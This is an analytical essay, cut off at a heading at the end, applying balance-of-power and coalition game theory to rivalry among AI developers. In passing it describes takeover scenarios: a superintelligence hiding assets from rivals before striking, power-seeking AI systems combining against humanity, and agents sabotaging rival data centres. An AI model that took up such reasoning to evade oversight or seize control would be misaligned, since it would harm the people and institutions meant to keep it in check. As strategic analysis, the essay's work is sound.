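# When coalition deterrence against a first mover breaks down among many capable AI developers

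## What coalition deterrence is and when it can fail

Coalition deterrence keeps any one member of a group from seizing control of the rest, because each member expects the others to act together against whoever tries. The idea comes from the study of international politics, where scholars use it to explain why no state has ever ruled all the others. It is now relevant to the companies and states that build the most capable AI systems, because several compete at once and some writers expect AI to give the winner more power than any state has ever had.

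A developer here is any company or state that builds and controls frontier AI. This example has five developers, of which A, B and C are companies and D and E are states. A's best system is some months ahead of the others', and A has more chips to run copies on. None of the other four could stop A alone. A's managers come to think that they could use their system to break into the other four's data centres and keep ruining their training runs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the extreme form of this, in which the developer of a superintelligence uses its advantage to "forcibly stop all other AI programs". What keeps A from trying?

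Scruples, the law, or fear of losing control of its own system might stop developer A from moving first. Under coalition deterrence, A holds back because it expects the other four developers to respond together and make the attempt fail or do A more harm than good.

A is the leader in this case and the others are followers. If A goes ahead, it becomes the first mover, the developer that first tries to turn its capability into lasting control over the others, openly or by breaking an agreement. A follower can also become the first mover if it fears falling further behind and decides to take the risk. Joint punishment is the costly action that the coalition's members then take together against the first mover.

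The coalition would not matter if A were far enough ahead to prevail over all the others combined, a lead usually called a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, use a stricter definition, in which the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible, because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the advantage depends on the gap between the leader and its rivals, not on how advanced the leader's system is. A very advanced system might give a decisive advantage over rivals who still have today's AI, but not over rivals who are one step behind. Those rivals might also close the gap by stealing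 the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system.

A coalition has no effective threat against a developer with a decisive strategic advantage. The hard cases are leaders somewhat short of that advantage, who are far enough ahead to be tempted to move first but still vulnerable to the coalition's response.

### What companies, states and AI agents can do to a first mover

Companies have the mildest tools. A chip maker can stop deliveries, a cloud provider can close an account, and a rival laboratory can shut off access to its models. Any of them can also go to court or ask a government to step in. Cutting off chips looks like the strongest of these tools because so few firms control the supply. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end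 AI chips, and that only a handful of suppliers provide the memory and the lithography machines. But an embargo would mainly slow down the next model A wanted to build, and the danger may lie in the one it already has. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it, so A could keep using its model on the chips it already had.

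States can order all of this through export controls and sanctions, and they can also use sabotage and force. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller writes that a state might use missile strikes, cyberattacks, assassinations, coercive threats or sabotage against a rival's AI programme. The sabotage could range from openly explosive to very subtle. Possible targets include laboratories, chip factories, power stations, the models and the people who work on them.

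A state also has power over the companies on its soil, which complicates the case of the five. If A's data centres are in D's territory, D may be able to shut A down with a court order and police, without a coalition. D may instead side with A, and the company's lead then becomes the state's. Foreign governments may assume that a company and its state work together even where the tie is weak. For example, Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

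AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on someone's behalf, have only the powers that a company or state gives them, since they own no chips and control no territory. An agent might watch a network for signs of attack, cut off a customer, bargain with other developers' agents or launch a cyberattack in retaliation. Agents make responses faster and may also make threats of retaliation more believable. Mueller mentions an automated response with no human in the loop as the ultimate way to make such a threat believable, and recalls the doomsday machine that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined. A could also use agents in these ways, and its agents would probably do the breaking in.

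### Four conditions

For the followers to deter A, four things have to hold:

1. The followers are strong enough together to defeat the move or to make it too costly.
2. They notice the move while they can still do something about it.
3. Enough of them act.
4. A expects all of this when it makes its decision.

Strength depends on what A wants and on what the others can do in reply, so counting chips or models isn't enough to judge it. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that a state with well-prepared nuclear forces would remain extremely hard to conquer, even for a rival with artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most important tasks. If Fearon is right and D has such forces, D needs no coalition to protect its territory. Those forces do much less to protect B and C, which are companies, and they are a poor response to an attack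 that only ruins D's training runs.

It also matters whether the followers are trying to block A's move, which deterrence theorists call denial, or to make A suffer for it, which they call punishment. Joint punishment, as defined above, includes both. Mueller points out that denial is weak when an attacker stands to lose very little by trying, because it then has little reason not to try even if it will probably fail. Some ways of attacking AI targets put very little at risk for the attacker, so strong security at the followers' data centres may not be enough to deter A from attacking them.

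Time matters more here than in most disputes between states. States usually keep one another to their agreements through repeated dealings, in which a state that cheats today is punished later. Patell and Guest observe that this assumes the others will have a later chance to punish it. A successful first mover would remove that chance, so the others have to punish it before its move is complete. The victims also may not know who attacked them. Mueller thinks that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but that quieter attacks may stay hidden, and an attacker that expects to stay hidden is very hard to deter by threats. Attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. In the case of the five, B might spend weeks treating its ruined training run as a software fault.

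How many followers must act depends on the size of A's lead. If A could beat any three of the four followers but not all four together, deterrence fails when even one doesn't act. If A's lead is smaller, the coalition can succeed without one or two members, but then each member has more reason to hope that it won't have to act.

Deterrence also depends on A's expectations. In Patell and Guest's account, a commitment is credible when adversaries believe the party making it will keep it, and in game theory they believe this because keeping it would be rational when the time came. Threats to punish often fail this test because punishing also harms the punisher. Mueller sees nuclear threats as a partial exception because even a small chance of catastrophe is enough to make an attacker hesitate. To make lesser threats credible, leaders can make public promises that would be embarrassing to break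 or draw a red line, though a red line also shows the opponent how far it can safely go. Other threats are credible without these measures because carrying them out after an attack would be in the threatener's own interest.

Deterrence depends on what A believes. It can fail even when the followers are strong, watchful and willing to act, because A misjudges them, and a bluff can work if A believes it. Deterrence also depends on what A expects to happen if it doesn't move. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, which went into a disastrous war because the alternative looked desperate. Similarly, if A is convinced that the others will cripple it whatever it does, their threat gives it no reason to wait.

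### Joining, switching sides and standing aside

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether enough followers act, and they have named the main possibilities. Suppose D detects A's attack and calls on the others for help.

E may balance, which means joining others against the strongest actor. *Grand strategy* (McCallion, 2024), an introduction to the balance of power, distinguishes external balancing, where states form alliances, from internal balancing, where a state builds up its own strength. Only external balancing produces a coalition. A developer that responds to A's lead by racing harder on its own is balancing internally, and B and C may see it as another threat.

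B may instead bandwagon, which means joining the strongest actor. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) opens with the question of whether states ally more often with the weaker or the stronger side. They may choose the stronger side out of fear or, as the title suggests, in the hope of sharing its winnings. B might well accept a licence to A's models and a promise of good treatment. This is worse for the coalition than B staying out, because A gains the strength that the coalition loses.

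C may pass the buck, leaving others to oppose A. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, give two motives for this. A state may want to avoid the burden of fighting, or it may expect to be relatively stronger after the others have worn each other down. The opposite error is chain-ganging, in which a state ties itself so closely to a reckless ally that it must follow the ally into war. They argue that leaders are more likely to chain-gang when they believe attack has the advantage, because they then cling to their allies, and more likely to pass the buck when they believe defence has the advantage, because they then think they can safely wait. Both errors require a third party strong enough to matter. If there are only two developers, they can deter each other, but neither can form a coalition against the other or pass the buck.

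### A pledge against any aggressor, or self-interest against the strongest

The followers might act together for two quite different reasons, and writers on AI do not always say which one they mean.

Under collective security, all members pledge in advance to oppose any aggressor, regardless of who the victim is. This is hard because members must agree on who the aggressor is, act even against a friend, and trust the others to do the same. The League of Nations attempted collective security and failed.

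In a balance of power, each state looks after its own survival and makes no such pledge. States combine against any state that threatens to dominate because the others would lose if it succeeded. The partners need not like one another. McCallion mentions alliances of Catholics with Protestants and of capitalists with communists, which lasted about as long as the common threat did.

Coalition deterrence can rest on collective security, a balance of power, or some of both, and what it deters depends on which. In the case of the five, if E, the weakest, secretly breaks an agreement on the size of training runs, collective security requires everyone to punish it. A balance of power gives the others little reason to do so, because E is no danger to them. If A instead breaks no rule but grows until it could defeat the rest, a balance of power gives the others reason to act, while a pledge against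 aggression does not yet apply.

### Acting before the move

So far the followers have waited for A to move, but they may decide not to wait. Mueller, Castillo and colleagues (2006) distinguish two kinds of early attack in *Striking First*, a RAND study of American strategy. A pre-emptive attack aims to strike first rather than second when a threat seems imminent, while a preventive attack aims to fight sooner rather than later because of a more distant threat, usually a shift in the balance of strength. Their examples are Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 for pre-emption and its raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981 for prevention. International law accepts true pre-emption as self-defence but usually does not accept prevention.

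If D and E disable A's data centres because they have learned that A will attack tomorrow, they are pre-empting the attack. Disabling them because A will be too strong in two years is prevention. Under the definition above, prevention makes D and E first movers only if they intend to go on to control the other developers. This distinction probably won't reassure A. A leader can also have preventive motives. Mueller notes that a state that already had artificial general intelligence might attack to preserve its advantage. If the attack were meant to make that advantage permanent, it would be a first move under the same definition.

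*Striking First* observes that it is hard to rally approval for an attack while the threat is uncertain, so it is easiest for the followers to form a coalition late, once A's intentions are clear. But if A's lead is growing, that is also when the coalition is weakest.

### The views and what divides them

People who accept all of these terms still disagree about whether the five developers would be safe from one another. The most hopeful view is that rivals will block any developer that comes close to dominance, because they would all lose if it succeeded. Others hold that a coalition lasts only if its weaker members can expect to be safe afterwards, including from their own partners. A gloomier view is that a lead in AI compounds, because better systems speed up work on still better ones, until the leader is stronger than any coalition. Some place the danger earlier and argue that striking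 first gives an advantage, because the attack can hit before the others can respond.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage is enough to deter a first mover, and they call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Some of their critics believe deterrence needs a binding agreement, with inspections and penalties settled beforehand. Some theorists suggest that AI agents might be able to commit to joint punishment in a way that people cannot, for instance by letting other agents read their decision procedures.

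Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact. Scholars dispute whether past rivals usually joined forces against a leader or more often waited, hid or sided with it. Forecasters differ over how long a lead in AI lasts and whether rivals can see it in time. It is also unclear whether AI agents cooperate with one another, and punish those that don't, reliably enough for a developer to rely on them for its survival.

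## The view that rivals will block any developer close to dominance

The hopeful view relies only on self-interest, as a balance of power does. Suppose there are five developers, and B helps A strip the other three of their chips and models. Once A is stronger than everyone who remains, nothing stops it from turning on B. B can foresee this, so it should refuse to help A reach that point, whatever A offers, and so should any other developer A approaches. Standing aside is no safer, because a developer that waits while A absorbs the others ends up alone with A.

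In 1942 the political scientist Quincy Wright described the balance of power as a system that keeps every state convinced that aggression would meet "an invincible combination of the others". Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, argued that balances tend to form even if every state aims for universal domination. If they are right, several selfish developers could be safer from one another than they seem.

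### A model of threats and concessions

Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook put the argument into mathematical form in 1986, and Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) developed it further in *System stability and the balance of power*. Each actor *i* holds an amount *r_i* of a single resource, which is both its strength in a fight and what it wants more of. The total, *R*, is fixed. Only a coalition that holds more than *R*/2 can take anything from the others, and it can take as much as it likes. An actor that holds more than *R*/2 by itself is predominant. Because it can beat all the others combined, no actor will agree to a division that makes another predominant.

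A threat is a new division of the resource, backed by a winning coalition whose members all gain from it. Those who would lose can reply with a counterthreat, a different division backed by a different winning coalition, usually one that lures away a member of the first. They can also hand over some of what they have. Roughly, a reply is viable if the actors who must consent to it prefer it to the original threat and nobody can then overturn it.

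Under the first theorem, a distribution is system-stable, meaning that every actor can secure its own survival, if and only if every actor is essential. An actor is essential if it belongs to at least one coalition that wins with all its members but would lose if any one of them left. Other actors have nothing to bargain with, because no coalition needs them to win.

Suppose there are five developers. A has 120 units, B and C have 50 each, and D and E have 40 each. The total is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. A loses alone but can win with any single partner, even E (120 + 40 = 160). The other four can beat A only if they all take part, since they hold 180 together and at most 140 if one drops out. Each of the five is therefore essential to at least one winning coalition.

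Now A and B threaten to wipe out E and split its 40 units equally. E answers by giving A 30 units.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 120 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| If A and B carry out the threat | 140 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| If E gives A 30 units instead | 150 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

A prefers 150 to 140, so it drops B and takes the gift. The division is then stable, because the other four together hold exactly 150 and cannot win without A, and A cannot grow because no partner will help it past half. E has lost three quarters of what it had but is safe.

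A and B could have made a cleverer threat, in which A takes 30 of E's units and B takes 10. A would then reach 150 whether it fought E or accepted a gift from E, so E survives only if A prefers the gift. Even a small disadvantage to fighting is enough to make A prefer it.

The leader, A, can also become the victim. If the other four combine against it, A can break up their coalition by giving B 100 units. B then holds 150, the most anyone will let it have, and A survives with 20. Everyone is therefore protected, but the leader can lose five sixths of its strength.

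A developer can be eliminated even when nobody in the group is close to dominance. If four developers have 80, 80, 60 and 40 units, the total is 260 and a coalition needs more than 130 to win. Any two of the first three can win, since the weakest pair holds 140. The fourth is inessential because it adds nothing to a pair that already wins and can't turn a single developer into a winner (80 + 40 is only 120). It also can't protect itself by lifting one of the strongest to exactly half the total, because that would take 50 units and it has only 40. The other three eliminate it by dividing its holdings. They can finish with 90, 90 and 80, for example, so that all of them gain and none becomes predominant.

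Niou and Ordeshook's second theorem concerns a stronger kind of safety, keeping one's present share. Shares stay fixed only if one actor holds exactly half of the total. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, calls such a system frozen. All other system-stable distributions allow threats and payments, so an actor may be certain to survive and still lose most of what it has.

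This makes the result less comforting for developers than it first sounds. Rivals start blocking A only when it reaches half of the total. In the worked example, A gains 30 units without a fight because E gives them to A in return for leaving the attack. A company that "survives" in this sense might keep its name and a few customers but lose its chips to the leader.

### Does the result survive without enforceable deals?

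Niou and Ordeshook's first model does not explain why coalition partners would keep their agreements. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, dropped enforceable agreements and had each state choose its own moves in sequence. Systems of two, three, four or five states could all be stable, but three-state systems were the most stable by Wagner's definition. The earlier model suggests why. If three actors each hold less than half of the total, any two can beat the third, so all three are essential whatever their exact shares. With four actors, one can be superfluous, as in the last example.

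In Wagner's model, a state attacked by two others survives because its attackers don't trust each other. If it resists only one of them, the other absorbs its resources unopposed. The attacker facing resistance then has reason to change sides before its partner grows too strong. How much the victim has left by then depends on how fast the unopposed attacker can absorb resources and how long the other two states need to redirect theirs. Among AI developers this could go badly for the victim, because an attacker might copy stolen weights in hours, while its partner could need weeks to notice and respond.

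The same mechanism helps to explain two of Wagner's odder conclusions, that conflict of interest promotes stability and that stability may fall when states become better able to make binding agreements. Two attackers that could bind themselves to a fair split would have no reason to turn on each other, and could eliminate their victim. Wagner also found that the more stable of the peaceful distributions were unequal, so a clear leader is not in itself a sign of danger.

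Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, later did without outside enforcement as well. They asked when balance of power and collective security could protect every state, and concluded only that there is at least one world, "albeit an abstract one", in which anarchy yields stability. In the working-paper version, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), they compared this world to the frictionless planes of physics.

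A model without coalitions also gives the hopeful view some support. In *Conflictual Peacetime International Politics* (Özgüler, 2013), each state divides its strength among all its possible opponents. With four states of strength 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the strongest can set about 0.38 against the second, 0.33 against the third and 0.28 against the fourth, and each of them can match it exactly. Such matching is possible as long as no state is stronger than all the others combined. Özgüler calls the outcome precarious, with every state equally insecure.

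### What the models take for granted

In Niou and Ordeshook's model the larger side always wins, but economists who study conflict more often assume that greater strength only improves the odds. In the simplest version, A's chance of beating the other four is its share of the total, which is 120 out of 300, or 40 per cent. Wright's invincible combination would then lose two times in five. If the winner takes everything, fighting would leave A with an average of 40 per cent of 300, or 120, which is what it already has. Any losses from the fighting itself should therefore deter a cautious A, though a reckless one might still try.

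The rule about winning also counts every bystander as an opponent. B, C and D hold 140 units between them and E holds 40, yet in the model they can't defeat E, because 140 is less than half of the total of 300. In reality they would easily defeat E unless A came to its aid. The definition of winning therefore assumes that outsiders will resist, which is part of what the optimists want to show. This assumption rules out buck-passing, one of the main reasons to doubt coalition deterrence.

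Complete information matters even more, because the outcome depends on who holds exactly half. Suppose A has hidden 5 units, perhaps in an unreleased model. Its true strength is 125, and the total is 305. E transfers 30 units to A, as before. A now holds 155 and the others hold 150, so the transfer that was supposed to freeze the system has made A predominant. Nobody can measure an AI developer's capability to within a couple of per cent. Özgüler lists similar problems for states, such as how to count nuclear weapons or forces that can move quickly from one front to another, and concludes that a single number can give only a rough idea of relative strength. A rough idea is enough for Özgüler's own model, but E needs to know how much it can safely give away.

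A may not have to split its AI capability among its rivals either. An army on one border can't fight on the others, but a method of breaking into data centres may work against every rival at once, and A can run many copies of the system that uses it. Özgüler's leader is weak because it has to cover several fronts, and A might not have that weakness.

Of the things E could hand over to A, chips are closest to the resource in the model, because A gains what E loses. But moving them takes time, and A needs power and buildings to run them. E's chips might also be in a country that would block their export.

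Weights are different, because E keeps the original when it gives A a copy. If the copy is worth 30 units to A, A reaches 150, but the other four still hold 180 and nothing has frozen. The copy would have to be worth 60 units, more than E's whole strength, to bring A level with the other four. A also already has the best model, so it may have little use for a weaker model's weights, apart from a special skill or some good training data.

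The concession works in the model because it is final, so A has all it can ever get and stops looking for more. E could also offer access, for instance by renting its chips to A, and keep the power to cut A off. But a leader whose position depends on a rival's contract has a reason to seize the chips while it can, so this option is less safe for E than it sounds.

So a weak developer may be essential by the arithmetic and still be unable to deliver anything A wants. I suspect this is the worst mismatch between the model and AI.

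The standstill at half also lasts only while nobody grows. In the book version, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose relaxed that assumption and the assumption that war costs nothing. Other theorists have removed the transfers, which makes survival harder to guarantee.

### Helping the stronger side

The optimists' argument requires the helper to consider what happens after the next fight. *In the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1999) compares three options for a threatened state: shifting its own resources towards defence, bargaining, or allying with others. To study alliances, Powell modelled how three states align, and Özgüler sums up the finding as "no general tendency to balance".

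Suppose, for example, that three developers have 45, 30 and 25 units, the two larger ones fight, and the smallest must pick a side. Assume that each side's chance of winning equals its share of total strength, and that the winners divide all 100 units in proportion to what they brought. If the smallest joins the strongest, it has a 70 per cent chance of getting about 36 units. If it joins the weaker side, it has a 55 per cent chance of getting about 45. Both choices average 25 units, so it has no reason to prefer either.

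Superior strength might count for more than its proportional share if the bigger side can overwhelm the smaller one quickly. If the odds depend on the square of each side's strength, bandwagoning is the better choice, because joining the strongest is worth about 30 units and joining the weaker side about 27.

Whichever side the smallest developer joins, winning leaves its partner with more than half of the 100 units. An optimist would object that it should avoid siding with the strongest, which would then hold 64 units and could eliminate it. But if it wins with the other developer, that partner holds about 55. The smallest developer would do best to keep all three in existence, but it may not have that choice once a fight has started.

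Other work also finds that states do not reliably balance. In *An Evolutionary Game Analysis of Balancing and Bandwagoning in Unipolar Systems*, Güner models a world with one superpower and finds that states may balance against it, bandwagon with it or split into two camps. Ruggiero (2023) fitted a model to international disputes from 1816 to 2014 and estimates that countries bandwagon. None of these models settles the matter. Wagner (1994), in *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, pointed out that scholars have defended every possible relation between the distribution of power and the likelihood of war, and that each follows from some plausible set of premises.

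### Many superintelligences

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. Their actors are AI systems that pursue power on their own account, and their model is about time. The first system needs a certain attack time to prepare a strike that would permanently disable the second. The second needs a certain defence time to protect itself, and it starts later by a lag time. The attack succeeds if

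attack time < defence time + lag time.

If an attack takes about 6 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 60 days, the first system almost certainly wins. If the attack takes 30 days and the lag is 15, with the same defence time, the first system's chance is about 0.3 per cent, allowing for a few days' uncertainty in each number. The condition favours the attacker even when attack and defence take equally long, because the defender starts later.

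A system that can win may still decide not to attack, depending on what it expects to happen if it fails. If it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 50, it should attack when its chance of success is above 20 per cent. A coalition could raise that threshold to 60 per cent by threatening sanctions or retaliation severe enough to reduce the value of a failed attack to 0. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that without a substantial penalty for failure, a potential attacker will almost always attack.

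This view rests mostly on the number of rivals. An attacker that wants sole control has to beat every rival, so each one that defends itself adds another way to fail. If an attacker had an independent 80 per cent chance against each of four rivals, it would have only a 41 per cent chance of beating them all. More rivals also mean more possible attackers, which gives each system more reason to focus on defence. Because the systems defend themselves separately, this isn't strictly coalition deterrence, and it could work even if they never cooperated. It fails, however, if one method of attack works against all of them.

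Uncertainty helps here, whereas in Niou and Ordeshook's model it could be fatal. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead is less likely to attack, since a stronger one may strike first. The two results are compatible because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the systems cannot make and keep bargains. The leader would therefore use accurate knowledge mainly to judge when it can win, while E needed it to work out its payment. Whether rivals should reveal their strength thus depends on whether they can strike deals.

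They don't recommend simply adding more projects. More projects would shorten the lags but also make it harder for humanity to decide against building such systems or to catch the dangerous ones.

A 2026 argument about AI governance is that the risk of detection can deter attackers. An attacker has to stay hidden through every step, and the defender may need to notice only one of them, although security experts often say that an attacker needs to succeed only once while the defender must succeed every time. If each step carries a 5 per cent chance of discovery, an operation with 30 steps has a 79 per cent chance of being discovered. Whether that deters an attacker depends on the stakes. An attacker that would gain 10 units if it stayed hidden and lose 40 if caught should hold back once the chance of discovery passes 20 per cent. On this view, a world of many powerful actors can be stable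 without a ruler, provided that attackers face this dilemma and know that they do.

The argument is strongest for a large, slow takeover, which is the kind that is most important for coalition deterrence to stop. Critics reply that a superintelligence might not need many visible steps. It could move some of its assets out of its rivals' sight, build new weapons there, and attack when retaliation could no longer destroy it, so being caught would then do it little harm.

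### Could the AI systems combine against humans?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that a world with many superintelligences would probably be safer for people than a world with one. Suppose each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system wins, humanity has only that 10 per cent chance, but about a tenth of a large population of systems would be on humanity's side, and people could gain influence as members of a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that people might also die as bystanders in wars among the systems.

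The holders of the other nine tenths might combine against humanity. Niou and Ordeshook's first theorem shows when people would have any leverage. If eleven AI systems held 9 units each and humanity held 1, any six systems would have 54 of the 100 units and win without human help, while five systems and humanity would have only 46. Humanity would therefore be inessential, like the developer with 40 units in the earlier example, and the systems could divide its share among themselves.

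One loyal ally would change this. If one of the eleven systems always sides with humanity, the two together hold 10 units. Five of the other systems hold 45, which is not enough to win, but adding the pair brings them to 55, so the pair is essential to that coalition. This is a better argument for the optimists than the comparison with small states, because it shows how a minority of aligned systems could protect people without being able to win on its own. The argument requires that the ally never accept a better offer.

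This view also requires the remaining ten systems to be rivals of one another. Wagner's finding that conflict of interest promotes stability is bad for humanity if the systems have less to fight over among themselves than they have with people. Several might be copies of one model, or might be able to check one another's promises in ways that people can't. Ten systems acting together would hold 90 units and need no one else's help. Making the systems more different might prevent this, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that it could also make them harder to align by a single method.

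They also say that their model doesn't suit a conflict between AI systems and humans, which they expect to look more like a conventional war. Their case for humans as coalition partners therefore rests on the analogy with small states. A small state usually has something to offer an alliance, such as a port, an army or a vote. To be useful allies, people would need to keep control of something the AI systems could not easily take or replace, perhaps the power supply or the chip factories.

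## The view that a coalition holds only if its weaker members are safe afterwards

Having something to offer may get a weak member into a coalition, but it won't necessarily secure its place once the coalition has won. Suppose the followers are strong enough together to stop the leader, but one of them would then dominate the rest. The weaker followers would only be replacing one dominant developer with another, so they may prefer to stay out. The leader then has little to fear from the followers, even though their combined strength exceeds its own.

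*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) develops a theory around this worry for ruling groups such as juntas, where no court can enforce a deal. Members are always tempted to expel one another, because fewer people then share the spoils, but the fear of being expelled next restrains them.

### When a winning group stays together

Each actor in the theory has a fixed amount of power that it cannot transfer, so the concessions that save weak actors in Niou and Ordeshook's model are impossible. In the simplest version, a group wins if it holds more than half of the power of everyone still present. The winners expel the rest, divide the spoils in proportion to their power, and can then do the same to one another, because promises not to aren't binding. This is a commitment problem: a bargain that would suit everyone fails because someone will later gain by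 breaking it.

A winning coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it could expel the rest and then hold together itself. This definition is recursive, so it is easiest to start with the smallest case. A single actor holds together trivially, but a pair does not, because the stronger partner has more than half of the pair's power and expels the weaker (Acemoglu and colleagues set exact ties aside). Three actors hold together unless one is more powerful than the other two combined. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of those two refuses because it would be expelled next.

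Here is the definition applied to a leader, A, and two possible sets of followers with the same total.

| | A | B | C | D | B, C and D together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced followers | 10 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| Lopsided followers | 10 | 7 | 2.5 | 2 | 11.5 |

Everyone's power adds up to 21.5, so a group needs more than 10.75 to win. A falls just short on its own, and B, C and D can beat it only if all three take part.

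The balanced followers can remove A and stay together. Once A is gone, a group needs more than 5.75 of the remaining 11.5. No single follower has that much, and in any pair that does, the stronger partner would expel the weaker. A can't save itself by recruiting followers, because it outweighs any two of them (10 against at most 8) and a recruit would expect to be expelled next.

When the followers are unequal, B would have 7 of the 11.5 remaining after A's removal and could then expel C and D without help. C and D foresee this and don't join B against A, which leaves B with 7 against A's 10. A can't find partners either, since it outweighs even B and C together (10 against 9.5). No winning group would last, so all four stay in place. The followers' ability to threaten A credibly therefore depends on how equal they are as well as on their total.

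Neither result applies straightforwardly to deterrence. The lopsided case looks peaceful only because the model, like Niou and Ordeshook's, counts bystanders as opponents. If C and D stand aside when A attacks B, A has 10 against 7. C and D would be at the winner's mercy whichever side won, so they have no strong reason to help either. In the balanced case, the followers remove A whether or not it has done anything wrong, because each of them gains from having one fewer rival. Their threat therefore gives A no reason to hold back.

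Adding a follower can also break up a coalition that would otherwise have worked. Suppose there are four nearly equal followers with 2.95, 2.9, 2.85 and 2.8, again 11.5 in total. If they removed A, any three of them could expel the fourth and then hold together, as three balanced actors do. The likely victim is the strongest, because the other three get larger shares without it. If it stays out of the coalition to avoid this, the remaining three have only 8.55, and A survives. Acemoglu and colleagues found that when power is nearly equal and a simple majority wins, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are self-enforcing.

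Perhaps the followers could weaken A instead of removing it. In the lopsided case, a joint punishment that cut A from 10 to 9.6 would leave all four safe. If it cut A to 8, A, B and D could form a lasting group and expel C, because at 8, 7 and 2 none of them would hold more than half of the group's total. C would not survive that, so it should refuse to join anything harsher than a mild punishment.

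The same reasoning can work against a leader, because a leader also needs supporters. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, list the breakdown of a dictator's support coalition among the internal threats to a regime. A company that tried to seize control would need its engineers and suppliers to cooperate, and they might wonder whether it would still need them afterwards.

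### When the winners take the losers' strength

The assumption that power is fixed fits AI poorly, because a winner might capture chips, data centres or model weights. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) analyses games in which winning makes the winner stronger. In these pillage games, any coalition can take wealth from any less powerful one, at no cost and with no risk of failure. A coalition's power can depend on its wealth and its number of members, but in the simplest version it is just the coalition's total wealth.

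Only developers who gain or lose from a raid take part in it. If three developers hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of all wealth, the second can take everything from the third while the first stays out. The raids stop at the resulting split of 50, 50 and 0, because neither remaining developer can beat the other. No raid is possible only when two developers each hold half of the wealth or one holds all of it.

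Other distributions may still last if players look further ahead than the next raid, and the idea of a stable set captures this. Saxton (2010), in *Strictly monotonic multidimensional sequences and stable sets in pillage games*, gives the definitions. One distribution dominates another if the players who would gain from the change are stronger, before the change, than those who would lose. A stable set is a collection of distributions that meets two conditions:

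- No distribution in the set dominates another one in the set.
- Every distribution outside the set is dominated by one inside it.

Which distributions are stable depends on what a coalition needs to win. *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan, 2003) considers a game in which a coalition with more than half of all wealth can take everything. The stable set contains the distributions in which one player holds half, however the others divide the rest, and those in which 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two players share everything equally. In the pillage game, raiders need only outweigh their victims, so a leader with half no longer protects the others by staying neutral. The stable set then excludes some distributions that are stable in the majority game and includes others that are not. *Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) restates Jordan's theorem that each player must hold everything,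 nothing, or a share of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. A split of 50, 30 and 20 is therefore stable in the majority game but not in the pillage game, where 50, 25 and 25 is stable. So is 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5, in which each player except the last holds as much as everyone listed after it combined.

Equal shares are stable in both games for four players but not for three. Suppose four developers hold 25 per cent each. Three of them could rob the fourth and hold a third each, but then two of those three could rob the other and hold 50 per cent each. The robbed member of the coalition would be left with nothing, so it won't join in the first place if it foresees this. Three equal developers lack this protection, because two can rob the third and then hold 50 per cent each, with nothing more to fear from each other.

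Acemoglu and colleagues make nearly the same argument, but they found that three balanced actors hold together and four do not. Their result differs from Jordan's because in their theory one member of a pair is always at least slightly stronger, so pairs break up and groups of three last. Jordan's players can be exactly tied, and then pairs last and groups of three break up.

The protection for four equal developers also depends on everyone expecting the same victim. If each of the three raiders thought it had a one-in-three chance of being robbed next, it would expect to finish with an average of a third of all wealth (a two-in-three chance of getting half). That is more than the quarter it started with, so a developer that cared only about its average wealth would join the raid. Jordan's proof that stable sets correspond to what far-sighted players would leave alone assumes that those players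 share one expectation about what follows each raid.

### Why so few distributions qualify

A stable set can't contain four distributions arranged so that A gains at each step, B loses, and nobody else is affected. At the second distribution, A can't be stronger than B, or A would take enough to reach the third. B can't be stronger than A either, or B would take enough to return to the first. They must therefore be exactly tied, and by the same reasoning they must also be tied at the third. But A is richer and B is poorer at the third than at the second, so they can't be tied at both.

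The argument also applies to groups of winners and losers. It rules out any run of four such distributions, so with a finite number of players, a stable set can contain only finitely many distributions. With three players and power equal to wealth, it contains nine: three in which one player owns everything, three in which two share equally, and three with shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter. Saxton proved that a stable set in a three-player pillage game can never contain more than 27 distributions, whatever determines power. *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) lowered the limit to 15 for games in which power varies fairly smoothly with a group's wealth and size and doesn't depend on who the players are.

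### How much depends on exact shares

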